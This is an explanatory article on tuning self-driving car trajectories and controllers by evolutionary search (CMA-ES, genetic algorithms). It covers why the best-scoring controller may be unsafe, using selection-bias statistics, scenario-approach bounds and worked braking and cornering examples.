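# Evolutionary optimisation of autonomous vehicle trajectories and controllers, and the safety problems of tuning by search

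## How evolutionary search is applied to driving

Evolutionary search optimises a design by generating a population of variants, scoring each one, keeping the best, randomly changing those to make new variants, and repeating the process. Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and their co-workers developed one branch of it for engineering problems in the 1960s and 1970s. In automated driving, engineers use it mainly to optimise the path a car should follow and the numerical settings of the software that keeps the car on that path. Each variant is called a candidate, and the rule that scores its driving is called the fitness function.

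The search returns whichever candidate scored best on the driving tests the engineers supplied. This creates a safety problem, because a candidate can score well either by driving well or by happening to suit some peculiarity of the tests.

### From the route to the steering wheel

Most automated cars divide their decisions into layers. *A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) describes four. A route planner chooses the roads. A behavioural layer picks the next manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or waiting at a stop line. A motion planner turns that manoeuvre into a reference trajectory, which is the path the car has to follow, with its speeds or times. A tracking controller sets steering, throttle and brake, and corrects the errors that appear because no model of the car is exact.

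Several kinds of tracking controller are common in research on tuning. Pure pursuit steers the car along a circular arc towards a point some distance ahead on the path. PID control (proportional, integral, derivative) computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by an adjustable gain. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the car to plan a few seconds ahead, carries out the start of that plan, then plans again.

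Pure pursuit makes a convenient example because one number largely governs it: the lookahead distance L, from the car to the point it steers towards. If α is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of that point, the arc has curvature

κ = 2 sin(α) / L

so for the same angle, halving L doubles the sharpness of the turn. O'Kelly, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *TunerCar*, a toolchain for tuning one-tenth-scale racing cars, describe what goes wrong at either end. Too short a lookahead makes the car oscillate about the path, and too long a lookahead makes it cut corners. The right value also depends on speed. The steering command grows more sensitive as the car goes faster, and engineers commonly lengthen L with speed to compensate, as Paden and colleagues note.

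### The search loop

The first step is to encode a candidate as a list of numbers. For a tracking controller, the list may hold three PID gains or a single lookahead distance. For a path, it holds the coordinates of points along the road. On one of its race tracks, TunerCar searched over 139 numbers, of which 130 described the path, six were physical properties of the car, such as its mass and tyre stiffness, and three were controller settings. The list would have been nearly twice as long if O'Kelly and colleagues had not calculated the fastest speed profile for each path by conventional convex optimisation. They used evolutionary search only for the part that had no such direct solution.

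Next, the candidate drives through one or more simulated scenarios. A scenario is a driving situation with a defined road, other road users and starting conditions; in a racing time trial, it is a track with no other cars. The fitness function reduces the drive to a score, such as the lap time. The program then selects the best candidates, varies them to produce a new population and repeats the process. *Gradient-free Multi-domain Optimization for Autonomous Systems* (Zheng, Betz and Mangharam, 2022) describes a successor to TunerCar in which a head computer draws the candidates and sends them to parallel workers, each of which runs a complete simulated vehicle and returns its performance.

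A large part of the appeal of evolutionary search is that it can test candidates in simulation over far more laps than a test track could host or most cars could withstand. After trying various settings, O'Kelly and colleagues settled on populations of 10,000 and kept the top 1%, so 100 candidates shaped each new generation. They ran many copies of their simulator at once, each about six times faster than real time.

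The evolutionary loop can also run on board while the car drives. In *MPC path-planner for autonomous driving solved by genetic algorithm technique*, Arrigoni, Braghin and Cheli (2021) designed a planner that evolves a new plan 20 times a second. Its candidates are possible steering and torque commands for the next 2.4 seconds. The planner simulates them with its own model of the car and treats every obstacle as moving at constant speed. Selection works as it does in offline tuning, but the test is much smaller, with the planner's short-term prediction replacing a library of scenarios.

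### Genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and CMA-ES

A genetic algorithm produces new candidates mainly by recombining old ones. In Arrigoni's planner, a full candidate would need 40 numbers, a steering rate and a torque rate at each of 20 time steps. The planner requires each rate to change linearly over time, so four numbers are enough. The first population contains the previous plan, small variations on it and some random candidates. Fitness is the reciprocal of a cost that adds up deviation from the lane centre, speed error, harsh control movements and penalties for approaching a limit or an obstacle.

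Roulette-wheel selection chooses parents with probability proportional to their fitness, so weak candidates occasionally become parents too. Crossover blends two parents by taking a random weighted average of each number. Mutation then multiplies some of the numbers by a random factor. The best candidate passes through unchanged, which is known as elitism, because a good plan could otherwise be lost. After a fixed number of generations, the car acts on the best plan so far. Arrigoni and colleagues accept that this plan will usually fall short of the optimum so that the car has one on time.

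An evolution strategy puts the weight on random change. It works directly on real numbers, adds normally distributed steps to them, and keeps the top candidates strictly by rank. (Genetic algorithms traditionally used strings of bits, but Arrigoni's uses real numbers as well, so the border between the families is not sharp.)

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, is the refined form that turns up most often in the racing work. Its population comes from a bell-shaped distribution. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes each new candidate as a draw from

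m + σ · N(0, C)

where m is the mean of the distribution, σ is an overall step size and C is a covariance matrix, which records how widely each setting varies and which settings vary together. After scoring, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best candidates and reshapes C so that steps like the successful ones become more likely. Suppose that longer lookaheads work well only at higher speeds. With two independent spreads the search would waste many draws on long lookaheads at low speed. The covariance matrix can tilt the cloud of candidates along the diagonal where the good combinations lie.

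None of these methods needs a gradient, which measures how the score would change if each setting moved slightly. Gradients often speed up learning when a simulator can supply them, but collisions make them unreliable. A car that clears a barrier by a centimetre and one that clips it may have almost identical settings but very different scores, and the gradient on the safe side does not reflect the sudden drop in score. On/off events, such as the triggering of an emergency brake, cause the same problem.

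*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) showed that such discontinuities bias the gradients a simulator computes from its own derivatives, while estimates from sampled scores stay unbiased but are often noisier. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) still lists contact and discontinuous dynamics as cases where simulator gradients are unreliable. Both papers study learning control policies in general, so they support sampling for driving only where the simulated task involves contact or switching.

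An evolution strategy uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a candidate that crashes can be ranked last without anyone having to choose a time penalty in seconds for the crash.

### One generation by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. A small-scale car uses pure pursuit, and the search tunes one setting, the lookahead distance. The first generation contains six distances, and the car drives one simulated lap with each.

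| Lookahead distance | Result | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | crash | 6 |
| 0.9 m | 64 s | 2 |
| 1.2 m | 62 s | 1 |
| 1.5 m | 65 s | 3 |
| 1.8 m | 69 s | 4 |
| 2.1 m | 74 s | 5 |

The program keeps the best three values, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 m. Their mean is 1.2 m and their deviations from it are −0.3, 0 and +0.3 m, so the spread (standard deviation) is √(0.18/3), or about 0.24 m. The program then draws the next generation of six values at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread. Roughly two-thirds of such draws fall between 0.96 and 1.44 m. The program simulates and ranks the new values, then selects again.

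Full CMA-ES can weight the better candidates more heavily. Under a simple scheme that Hansen suggests, the first, second and third candidates get weights of 3, 2 and 1, which would make the new mean 1.15 m. CMA-ES also measures spread from the old mean, here 1.35 m, which gives about 0.29 m instead of 0.24 m. Spread about the new mean is always smaller, and a search that uses it can narrow the spread of its population too early and stop before it reaches the optimum. CMA-ES adjusts the step size separately, based on how the mean has moved over recent generations. The steps grow if successive moves keep pointing the same way and shrink if they cancel out. When there is more than one setting, CMA-ES also adapts the correlations between them.

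Driving papers do not always use the full version of CMA-ES. Zheng and colleagues describe the original TunerCar's optimiser as a simplified version that lacked control over the balance between exploring and refining.

Even this toy search has a safety problem. The car crashed at 0.6 m and finished at 0.9 m, so the boundary lies somewhere between them, and the search is not designed to locate it. The weighted mean moved closer to that boundary because the lap at 0.9 m was a second faster than the lap at 1.5 m. About one draw in nine from the new bell curve will land below 0.9 m. If the car completes a fast lap using one of those draws, that draw becomes a parent, however narrowly the car missed the wall.

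### What a search can exploit or exceed

An exploit is behaviour that raises the score through a flaw in the scoring rule, the simulator or the tuning set, without improving the driving. A search can also produce a trajectory or controller that requires more than the physical car can do. Distinguishing these problems is useful because a test that exposes one may miss the others.

The scoring rule is the most obvious thing for the search to exploit. TunerCar discards and replaces any candidate whose trajectory touches the edge of the track, then ranks the rest by lap time. This is sensible for a race, but it gives no extra credit for clearing a wall by half a metre rather than a centimetre. Arrigoni's planner adds steep but finite penalties to its cost function for lane edges and obstacle distances, instead of treating them as absolute limits. With badly chosen weights, a trajectory that breaks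 a limit could therefore score better than one that respects it.

Evolutionary search can also exploit errors in the simulator. The reality gap is the difference between how a candidate behaves in simulation and on a physical car, and O'Kelly and colleagues state that no simulator can perfectly emulate the target. Theirs moves the car in a flat plane and merges the left and right wheels, so a simulated car can never lift an inside wheel in a corner. Such an error matters more in evolutionary search than it would with a human designer unaware of it, because any candidate that happens to benefit from the error ranks higher. Zheng and colleagues warn of behaviour that exploits the simulated dynamics, and there are recorded cases of this.

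Physical limits need separate attention because even a score that measures the right thing can reward a candidate for relying on grip that the tyres do not have. These limits are hard to measure. O'Kelly and colleagues found a friction coefficient of 0.523 by dragging their small car sideways across linoleum, and a mean maximum deceleration of 13.3 m/s² in speed tests. On level ground without aerodynamic downforce, that coefficient would allow only about 5.1 m/s². Differences of surface or the curve-fitting may explain part of the discrepancy, but a simulator that used the higher figure would favour candidates that brake far too late. The TunerCar search space also included the friction coefficient, within a range judged achievable. That suits a competition where teams may change their tyres, but a search cannot choose the grip of a fixed car on a wet road.

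The result of a search also depends on the choice of tests. The tuning set consists of the scenarios used to score candidates during the search, and the held-out set consists of scenarios used only to judge the search's result. In the toy example, the tuning set is a single lap of a single track. A lookahead of 1.2 m may be best there because of two particular corners, while a track with long fast bends might favour 1.8 m. Gains on the tuning set that do not carry over to other scenarios from the same source are overfitting. Noisy scores also create selection bias, because the best score among many candidates tends to overstate the winner's true quality. TunerCar tuned and timed its cars on the same tracks, which is fair where the course is known in advance but does not show how the same settings would perform on a new one.

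A held-out set is the standard check against both overfitting and selection bias, but it has limits. If the held-out tracks run in the same simulator with the same fitness function, a candidate that scores well because of faulty tyre physics will score well there too, and will pass. The check also becomes less reliable with reuse, because once engineers adjust the search in response to the held-out results and run it again, those scenarios have begun to influence which candidate wins. The team then needs new ones.

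## Why the best-scoring controller may be unsafe: the mathematical argument

The controller that scores best in a long search can still be unsafe for two reasons. The tuning set may be so small that an unsafe controller passes by luck. The set may also lack a kind of situation that occurs on the road, in which case an unsafe controller can pass without luck. Drawing more scenarios from the same source makes a lucky pass less likely, but it does not add the missing situations.

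### Selection bias

Suppose a search has 1,000 candidates, and each would fail in 2% of driving situations. Engineers test each candidate on 100 scenarios drawn at random from those situations. A candidate passes one scenario with probability 0.98 and all 100 with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. About 133 candidates should therefore pass every scenario, although each would still fail in 2% of driving situations.

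The expected number is 133 whether the candidates share the same 100 scenarios or each get their own, because each has a 13% chance of a perfect record and expectations add even when the results are related. With separate scenarios, the number of perfect records has a standard deviation of about 11. In the extreme case where all 1,000 candidates share one set of scenarios and fail in exactly the same 2% of situations, either all of them pass or none do, and the standard deviation is about 339. Candidates bred from the same parents probably have many failures in common, so a team testing them on shared scenarios could easily see far more or far fewer perfect records than 133.

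In this example, selection distorts only the estimate, because the winner is no worse than the rest. If ten of the 1,000 candidates were instead much better, failing in only 0.1% of situations, about nine of them would pass all 100 scenarios, along with about 131 of the other 990. An engineer who picked a perfect scorer at random would get one of the poor ones about 94% of the time. A search is likely to do worse than a random pick if its fitness function breaks ties by lap time and the poor candidates are faster because they leave smaller margins.

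The same bias affects scores that vary continuously. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that it arises even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. The bias grows with the number of options. If all controllers are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise, the highest of three scores exceeds that controller's true quality by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise, and the highest of 1,000 exceeds it by about 3.2.

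### How many scenarios rule out a lucky winner

Let ε be the highest failure rate the engineers will accept. A candidate with a higher rate passes N independent scenarios with probability below (1 − ε)^N. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So if there are K candidates, fixed before anyone draws the scenarios, the chance that any unacceptable one passes all N is at most

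K(1 − ε)^N

This holds even if the candidates share scenarios and fail in related ways. To keep the chance below δ, it is enough to use

N = (1/ε) · ln(K/δ)

scenarios, rounded up. The table gives the results for ε = 1% and δ = 5%, which is 95% confidence.

| Candidates covered | Failure-free scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 300 |
| 10,000 | about 1,220 |
| 2^48 (about 281 trillion) | about 3,630 |

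*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) proved a more general version that lets the chosen candidate fail a few scenarios. By its formula, with 10,000 candidates, tolerating ten failures raises the number of scenarios needed from 1,220 to about 3,780.

In evolutionary search, only the first generation meets the condition that candidates are fixed in advance, because the program draws those candidates before any scores exist. Later candidates depend on the scores, since their parents were selected for doing well on these particular scenarios. Setting K to the total number of candidates tested does not solve this problem.

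The last row of the table does cover an adaptive search. A controller with six settings, each with 256 possible values, has 256^6 = 2^48 combinations, and anyone could list them before drawing a scenario. The bound therefore applies to the whole list, so with 95% confidence, no unacceptable combination passes all 3,630 scenarios. Whatever route the search takes, it must end at one of the listed combinations, and the guarantee covers that combination if it has passed every scenario.

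N grows with the logarithm of K, so even an enormous grid needs only a manageable number of scenarios when there are few settings. Each additional setting with 256 values adds about 555 scenarios. The 139 numbers in TunerCar's largest search, with 256 values each, would need about 77,400.

### Held-out sets and the rule of three

A fresh held-out set avoids this problem. Only the final winner is tested on its N scenarios, so K is 1, however many candidates the search tried. If the winner has no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/N (the rule of three), because (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N when p is small. The limit is about 1% after 300 scenarios without a failure, but about 3% after 100, which would not exclude the 2% candidates of the first example.

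Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety when a team keeps retuning its controller until a version passes. Suppose the team tries up to 20 versions, tests each on 300 new scenarios and stops when one completes all 300 without failing. If every version fails in 1% of situations, each has a 4.9% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

Reusing the same 300 scenarios would also cause overfitting to the held-out set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm that limits what the analyst learns from each test, so that many adaptively chosen hypotheses can be tested on one set. This protection is limited because, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains, the algorithm leaks some information whenever the analyst proposes a hypothesis that is overfitted to the other data. The number of such proposals it can handle grows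 only with the square of the set's size.

The simpler remedy is to draw new scenarios for every attempt and slightly more of them each time. Under one schedule that Alamo and colleagues discuss, attempt number k needs

(1/ε) · ln(π²k² / 6δ)

failure-free scenarios. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 350 for the first attempt and 949 for the twentieth. The chance of ever approving an unacceptable version then stays below 5%, however many attempts the team makes.

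### Missing coverage: the braking gap

All these limits apply only to the source from which the engineers drew the scenarios, so they do not cover any kind of situation that the source lacks.

In a simple example, one car follows another, both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). When the leader brakes, the follower reacts after 1 s and then brakes at 8 m/s². A search tunes the gap between the cars, using a fitness function that rewards short gaps and rejects any candidate that collides. The leader brakes at 4 m/s² in every tuning scenario.

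During the follower's reaction time, the leader slows to 16 m/s and the gap shrinks by 2 m. The follower then brakes harder than the leader and matches its speed one second later, at 12 m/s. The gap shrinks by another 2 m in that second and widens afterwards. A gap just over 4 m therefore passes every scenario, and a search that rewards short gaps will converge on it.

If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops in 25 m. The follower needs 45 m, including the 20 m it covers before it starts to brake, so the gap has to be at least 20 m. A 5 m gap shrinks to 1 m during the reaction time, and by then the follower is 8 m/s faster than the leader. Both cars then brake equally hard, so the difference in speed stays the same, and they collide an eighth of a second later at a relative speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h).

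| Leader's braking | Gap needed | Relative speed at impact with a 5 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 4.0 m | no collision |
| 5 m/s² | 6.7 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | 11.7 m | 5.3 m/s |
| 7 m/s² | 16.4 m | 6.8 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 20.0 m | 8.0 m/s |

The number of scenarios makes no difference here. Testing against a million leaders braking at 4 m/s² would lead to the same gap being accepted as testing against ten. More scenarios do help when harder braking is rare in the source rather than absent. If one leader in 1,000 braked at 8 m/s², a random sample of 300 scenarios would have a 74% chance of including none of them, but a sample of 3,000 would have only a 5% chance.

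Engineers can also calculate the gap from mechanics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, and defined a safe following distance as one at which the rear car will not hit the front car whatever the front car does, within assumed limits on braking and acceleration. The formula, which *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) also uses, is

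d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v and u are the speeds of the follower and the leader, τ is the follower's reaction time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the leader. With a = 0 and b = B = 8 m/s², the formula gives the 20 m found above.

The formula compares the places where the two cars stop, and its proof relies on the leader braking at least as hard as the follower. For a leader that brakes at 4 m/s², it gives −5 m and does not account for the gap shrinking by 4 m during the manoeuvre. The formula also depends on someone choosing B correctly. That choice is still a judgement about coverage, but B is a single number that other engineers can check against measurements of real braking.

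The total variation distance between the source and the road limits how much a mismatch between them can raise a controller's failure rate. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is s, a controller that fails in at most ε of the source's situations fails in at most ε + s of those on the road. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) derives the same additive penalty for another kind of statistical guarantee.

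Suppose a leader brakes hard in 2% of real situations and in none of the source situations, and the two otherwise match. A limit of 1% in the source then becomes 3% on the road. No one can estimate s from the tuning set alone, because it doesn't include the hard-braking situations.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, a body of results in control theory, goes back to Calafiore and Campi's *Uncertain convex programs* (2005). Engineers draw N scenarios independently from the same source and choose the best-scoring design that satisfies all of them. The theory gives an upper bound on the probability that this design will fail a new scenario from that source, even if the engineers do not know the source's probability distribution.

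The original results require convexity, which means that for each scenario, any weighted average of two acceptable designs must also be acceptable. Braking gaps meet this condition, because if gaps of 21 m and 30 m are both safe, so is 25 m. Paths around an obstacle do not, because passing on the left and passing on the right may both be safe while the average of the two paths hits the obstacle.

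If a convex problem has d adjustable settings, a sufficient number of scenarios is

N ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/β) + d)

where β is the accepted chance of drawing a misleading sample. *From Global to Local* (2026) still uses this simple form. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved a sharper result. The probability that the design's failure rate exceeds ε is at most

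Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N.

The proof uses support constraints, which are scenarios whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d settings has at most d of them. The remaining scenarios did not shape the design, so they work like a test that it passed. The braking example has one setting, the gap, which the hardest-braking leader alone determines. The sum then reduces to (1 − ε)^N, so 300 scenarios give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, even though the search could choose from infinitely many gaps.

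For ten settings, ε = 1% and β = 0.00001, the sharper result requires 2,942 scenarios and the simple formula 4,303. For six settings at 95% confidence, a convex problem needs about 1,050 scenarios, while a non-convex problem needs about 3,630 under the grid bound with the 256-value grid.

None of this corrects for situations missing from the sample. A sample of 300 leaders that all brake at 4 m/s² satisfies every condition of the theorem. The resulting guarantee for a gap just over 4 m is correct for leaders from that source, but the car will still hit a leader that brakes at 8 m/s².

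### Guarantees without convexity

Controller tuning is seldom convex, and without convexity every scenario may be a support constraint. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a paper on scheduling power stations, points out that these proofs use convexity only to limit the number of support constraints. If something else limits that number, the classical result still holds, provided the problem also meets a technical condition called non-degeneracy.

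Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, counted the relevant scenarios after finding the solution. Their procedure tunes the design on all N scenarios, removes one and tunes again. If the result is unchanged, that scenario stays out; otherwise it goes back in. After working through the list, the procedure is left with k scenarios that reproduce the original design. With confidence 1 − β, the design's failure rate is then at most

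1 − [β / (N · C(N, k))]^(1/(N−k))

For N = 1,000 and β = one in a million, the limit is 5.4% if k = 6 and 7.7% if k = 11. The theorem does not require non-degeneracy, and it covers algorithms that return suboptimal designs. Campi and colleagues give PID tuning as an example of the decisions they mean.

Applying this result to an evolutionary search is possible but difficult. The same scenarios must always produce the same design, so the program has to fix its random numbers in advance. The counting procedure may repeat the entire search 1,000 times. If the fitness function averages over all scenarios, removing any one of them shifts the scores, and even a small shift can change which candidates become parents and therefore every later generation. Almost every scenario might then count as relevant, and the limit would approach 100%. Scoring each candidate by its worst scenario could reduce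 the number of relevant scenarios, since most removals would leave a given score unchanged.

The theorem also requires the final design to satisfy every scenario in the sample. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) developed a version for designs that violate some of them. Their earlier paper, *The risk of making decisions from data* (2021), extended a sharper family of bounds beyond convex problems, and *Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti, 2024) confirmed that the main results hold without convexity. The 2021 extension assumes that the decision rule responds consistently when scenarios are added. An evolutionary search may not meet that assumption, because an extra scenario can change the course of the search even if the current best design already satisfies it.

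For most evolutionary tuning, a fresh held-out set is simpler and gives a tighter limit on the failure rate. If the controller passes all 1,000 new scenarios, the limit is 1.4%, compared with 5.4% from the scenario approach with k = 6 at the same one-in-a-million risk of error. But the scenario approach uses the same 1,000 scenarios for both tuning and the guarantee, which matters when scenarios are expensive to collect.

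### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

Specialists agree that some of these bounds require far more scenarios than a design needs. Alamo and colleagues call sample sizes computed in advance potentially "overly conservative", because they come from a worst-case analysis and grow at least linearly with the number of settings. Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A scenario approach for non-convex control design*, make the same criticism of bounds from statistical learning theory, the older way to get guarantees for non-convex problems. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) calls the sample sizes that loose bounds produce "astronomical".

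Campi and colleagues tested how large the gap can be on a simulated linear system with two state variables. They chose eight successive control inputs, each a whole number from −5 to 5, to bring the system close to the origin despite random variation in its dynamics. The best bound available in advance allowed up to 511 relevant scenarios out of 1,000, too many for any useful conclusion. They repeated the experiment 100 times with new samples and never found more than seven. The limits on the failure rate based on these counts ranged from 3.9% to 5.9%, and all 100 held when they checked them. However, the system was much simpler than a car in traffic.

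Other work reduces the pessimism by using the structure of the problem. In *Robust non-convex optimization with structured constraints*, Gallo, Falsone and colleagues limit the number of relevant scenarios before solving the problem, provided that the design variables and the uncertain quantities enter the constraints separately. Closed-loop driving usually doesn't meet this condition, because the effect of a steering gain depends on the current grip and speed.

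This criticism applies less to the other results. Campi and Garatti's convex bound is exact for a whole class of problems, so no one can improve it without assuming more about the problem. The grid bound does require some unnecessary scenarios, because it treats lookahead distances of 1.200 m and 1.201 m as separate chances of a lucky pass even though they would fail in nearly the same places. But the number of scenarios required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. At ε = one in a million, a single candidate needs about 3 million failure-free scenarios and 10,000 candidates need about 12 million. These numbers are large mainly because the failure rate is so low, which is also why proving safety on public roads takes so many miles.

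An overly pessimistic bound can lead a team to reject a good controller or keep testing it, but it does not make a bad controller look safe as long as the bound's assumptions hold.

### Are real scenarios independent draws?

Independence is the assumption most open to doubt. The theorems require scenarios that are independent and come from the same distribution, and current work still requires this. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software tool for convex scenario problems, states its guarantees for such scenarios.

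Clips recorded on the same trip are not independent, because they share the weather, the road and often the same surrounding cars. In the extreme case, 300 clips might be 30 situations, each recorded ten times. A controller that passes all of them has passed only 30 independent tests, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate of about 10% instead of 1%. Real clips fall somewhere between copies and independent draws, and the number of clips alone does not show where. A cautious team would count trips or locations instead of clips, and keep whole trips out of the tuning set.

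Dependence between scenarios weakens the guarantees and also makes selection bias a greater concern. In the opening example, each candidate failed in 2% of situations and had to pass 100 scenarios. If those 100 were ten situations recorded ten times each, a candidate would pass them all with probability 0.98^10, about 82%. The expected number of candidates with perfect records would rise from 133 to about 817.

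Other drivers create a different problem because they react to the controller. A driver who would cut into a 20 m gap may stay out of a 5 m one, so a recording made with one gap does not show the traffic that another gap would produce. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies problems in which the decision changes the distribution of scenarios. Its finite-sample guarantee applies to a fixed design, with scenarios drawn from the distribution that design produces. For a tuned car, that would mean collecting new scenarios with the winning controller in charge, on the road or in a simulation where the other drivers respond realistically.

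## Simulation studies that evolve the path

Overfitting matters less in path optimisation than in controller tuning, because a path is meant for one road and should fit it closely. The usual problems are that the score measures the wrong thing, the map differs from the road, or the path needs more grip than the tyres have.

### How a path becomes a list of numbers

The most direct encoding is a list of waypoints, each with x and y coordinates. Waypoints can describe any path, even a three-point turn, but a small mutation can put a sharp kink in a good one. Suppose the waypoints lie 5 m apart on a straight road and a mutation moves one of them half a metre sideways. The circle through that point and its two neighbours has a radius of about 25 m, which is a tight bend. With waypoints 20 m apart, the same mutation gives a radius of about 400 m, which a driver would barely notice.

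Describing a path by sideways offsets takes half as many numbers as using pairs of coordinates. The program marks points along the centreline and gives each one a single offset. In *Genetic Algorithm in Trajectory Optimization for Car Races* (Vrajitoru, 2019), the offsets range from −1 at the left edge of the road to +1 at the right. This range keeps the car's centre on the road, but not necessarily the whole car. A line of offsets also can't turn back on itself, so the search will never find a manoeuvre that includes reversing.

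A spline is a smooth curve that passes through or near a few control points. Its curvature can change gradually, which suits a car because the steering wheel can't jump from one angle to another. But the curve has little freedom between control points. If they are 30 m apart, even a long search is unlikely to find a path that goes round a parked car and returns to its lane within 15 m.

Some searches encode the car's motion and calculate the path from it. *Genetic Algorithms Applied to Determine Optimal Trajectories of High Speed Ground Vehicles* (2008) evolved acceleration profiles and integrated them to find the fastest line round a track. This makes it easy to respect the car's acceleration limits, but a change in the first corner shifts the rest of the path, so a car that took the final corner well may now leave the track there. Evolving a fixed sequence of steering and pedal commands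 has the same weakness.

The encoding in Arrigoni and colleagues' planner cannot represent a complete lane change in a single plan. Its four numbers make the steering rate change linearly over the 2.4-second plan, so the rate crosses zero at most once and the steering wheel can reverse direction only once. A full lane change needs two reversals, because the wheel must turn one way, turn back past the centre and then straighten. The car can still change lanes by replanning on the way, but the planner never scores the whole manoeuvre.

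### Cornering speed and grip

A car of mass m that takes a bend of radius R at speed v needs a sideways force of mv²/R. On a level road, without aerodynamic downforce, its tyres can supply at most μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². The mass cancels when the two are equal, which gives the highest possible cornering speed:

v = √(μgR)

In a bend with a 30 m radius, grip limits cornering speed to 16.3 m/s (59 km/h) on a dry road with μ = 0.9 and 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) on a wet one with μ = 0.5. A search that minimises travel time on the dry road will push the speed towards 16.3 m/s, because a car that leaves grip unused takes longer to get through the bend.

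On the wet road, 16.3 m/s is about a third too fast. Even if the tyres held their maximum grip, the car could turn no tighter than a 54 m radius at that speed. After 20 m of the bend, the car would be about 3 m wide of its line, enough to put it in the next lane. It would need at least 12 m of straight wet road before the bend to slow down in time.

This will happen even if the map of the path is perfect, because the error is in the speed. Testing on more dry bends would not reveal it. Engineers can calculate the speed profile from a cautious friction estimate instead of letting the search choose it, but the car will then drive more slowly than it needs to whenever the road has more grip than they assumed.

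Planning on board still depends on friction. Arrigoni and colleagues ran simulations in which the planner's model assumed a coefficient of 0.7 while the road's coefficient ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. The turns had radii of 9.2 and 5.3 m. By the formula, the limit in the tighter turn is 6.0 m/s at 0.7 and 3.2 m/s at 0.2, so a plan close to the model's limit would have the car turning at nearly twice the speed that the slipperiest road allows. Frequent replanning lets such a system respond once the car has left its line, but unless the system also updates its friction estimate, the next plan will again rely on grip that the road doesn't have.

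### Cleaning up a recorded drive

Evolutionary search can also clean up a path that a person has driven. A GPS receiver records many closely spaced points, each with some error. If the points are 1 m apart, a half-metre error in one of them creates a bend with a radius of about 1.25 m, which is tighter than a car can turn. The on-board computer also takes longer to process a long list of points.

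In *Evolutionary optimization of autonomous vehicle tracks*, Serrano, Alonso and colleagues (2005) recorded a manual drive by GPS, then used an evolution strategy to reduce the number of points and remove noise that would have pushed the car sideways off its intended line. After they adjusted the algorithm's settings by trial, its reference tracks were very close to ones an expert had optimised by hand, and performed similarly in autonomous driving. This is evidence that a search can save an expert's time, but because the expert's track was the standard of comparison, it does not show that the evolved tracks are safer than the expert's.

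Thinning can remove most of a path's points. Arrigoni and colleagues reduced a GPS trace of about 12,000 points to 114. In bends, however, thinning makes the path less accurate. If the car drives straight from one point to the next, it cuts inside the true curve by up to about s²/(8R), where s is the spacing between points and R is the bend's radius. On a bend of 30 m radius, points 20 m apart would take the car 1.7 m inside the original line, compared with 10 cm for points 5 m apart. A search that rewards short lists of points therefore needs a penalty for deviation. The penalty should preferably use the largest deviation, because one badly cut corner may barely change the average on a path with a long straight.

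### Racing lines and the cost of a substitute score

A racing line is meant to give a short lap time. Simulating a lap for every candidate is slow, so a search might instead score each line on something quicker to compute that seems to correlate with lap time, such as its length.

Vrajitoru evolved paths for two tracks in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The simulator did not supply the track's geometry directly, so a car first drove round slowly and reconstructed it from sensor readings. The genetic algorithm then evolved the offsets with a population of 100 for up to 5,000 generations. In preliminary tests, path length had worked better than curvature as the fitness function.

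The program divided each track at its straights and evolved the sections separately. This produced good lines within sections but sideways jumps between them, because no section's score depended on its neighbours. Fixing the line to the middle of the road at every join removed the jumps and improved the result.

On both tracks, the evolved line was shorter than the three alternatives: the centreline, a line built from standard cornering curves, and a straightened and smoothed version of that line. All four lines then guided a simulated car set to a constant 80 km/h.

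| Line | E-Track 5: mapped length | E-Track 5: race time | E-Road: mapped length | E-Road: race time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centreline | 649 | 76.79 s | 3,261 | 151.97 s |
| Standard curves | 595 | 73.42 s | 3,545 | 146.27 s |
| Standard curves, smoothed | 586 | 73.51 s | 3,244 | 147.79 s |
| Evolved for length | 571 | 73.42 s | 3,221 | 150.45 s |

On the easier track, the evolved line was only as fast as the standard curves. On E-Road, it was 9% shorter on the map but more than four seconds slower.

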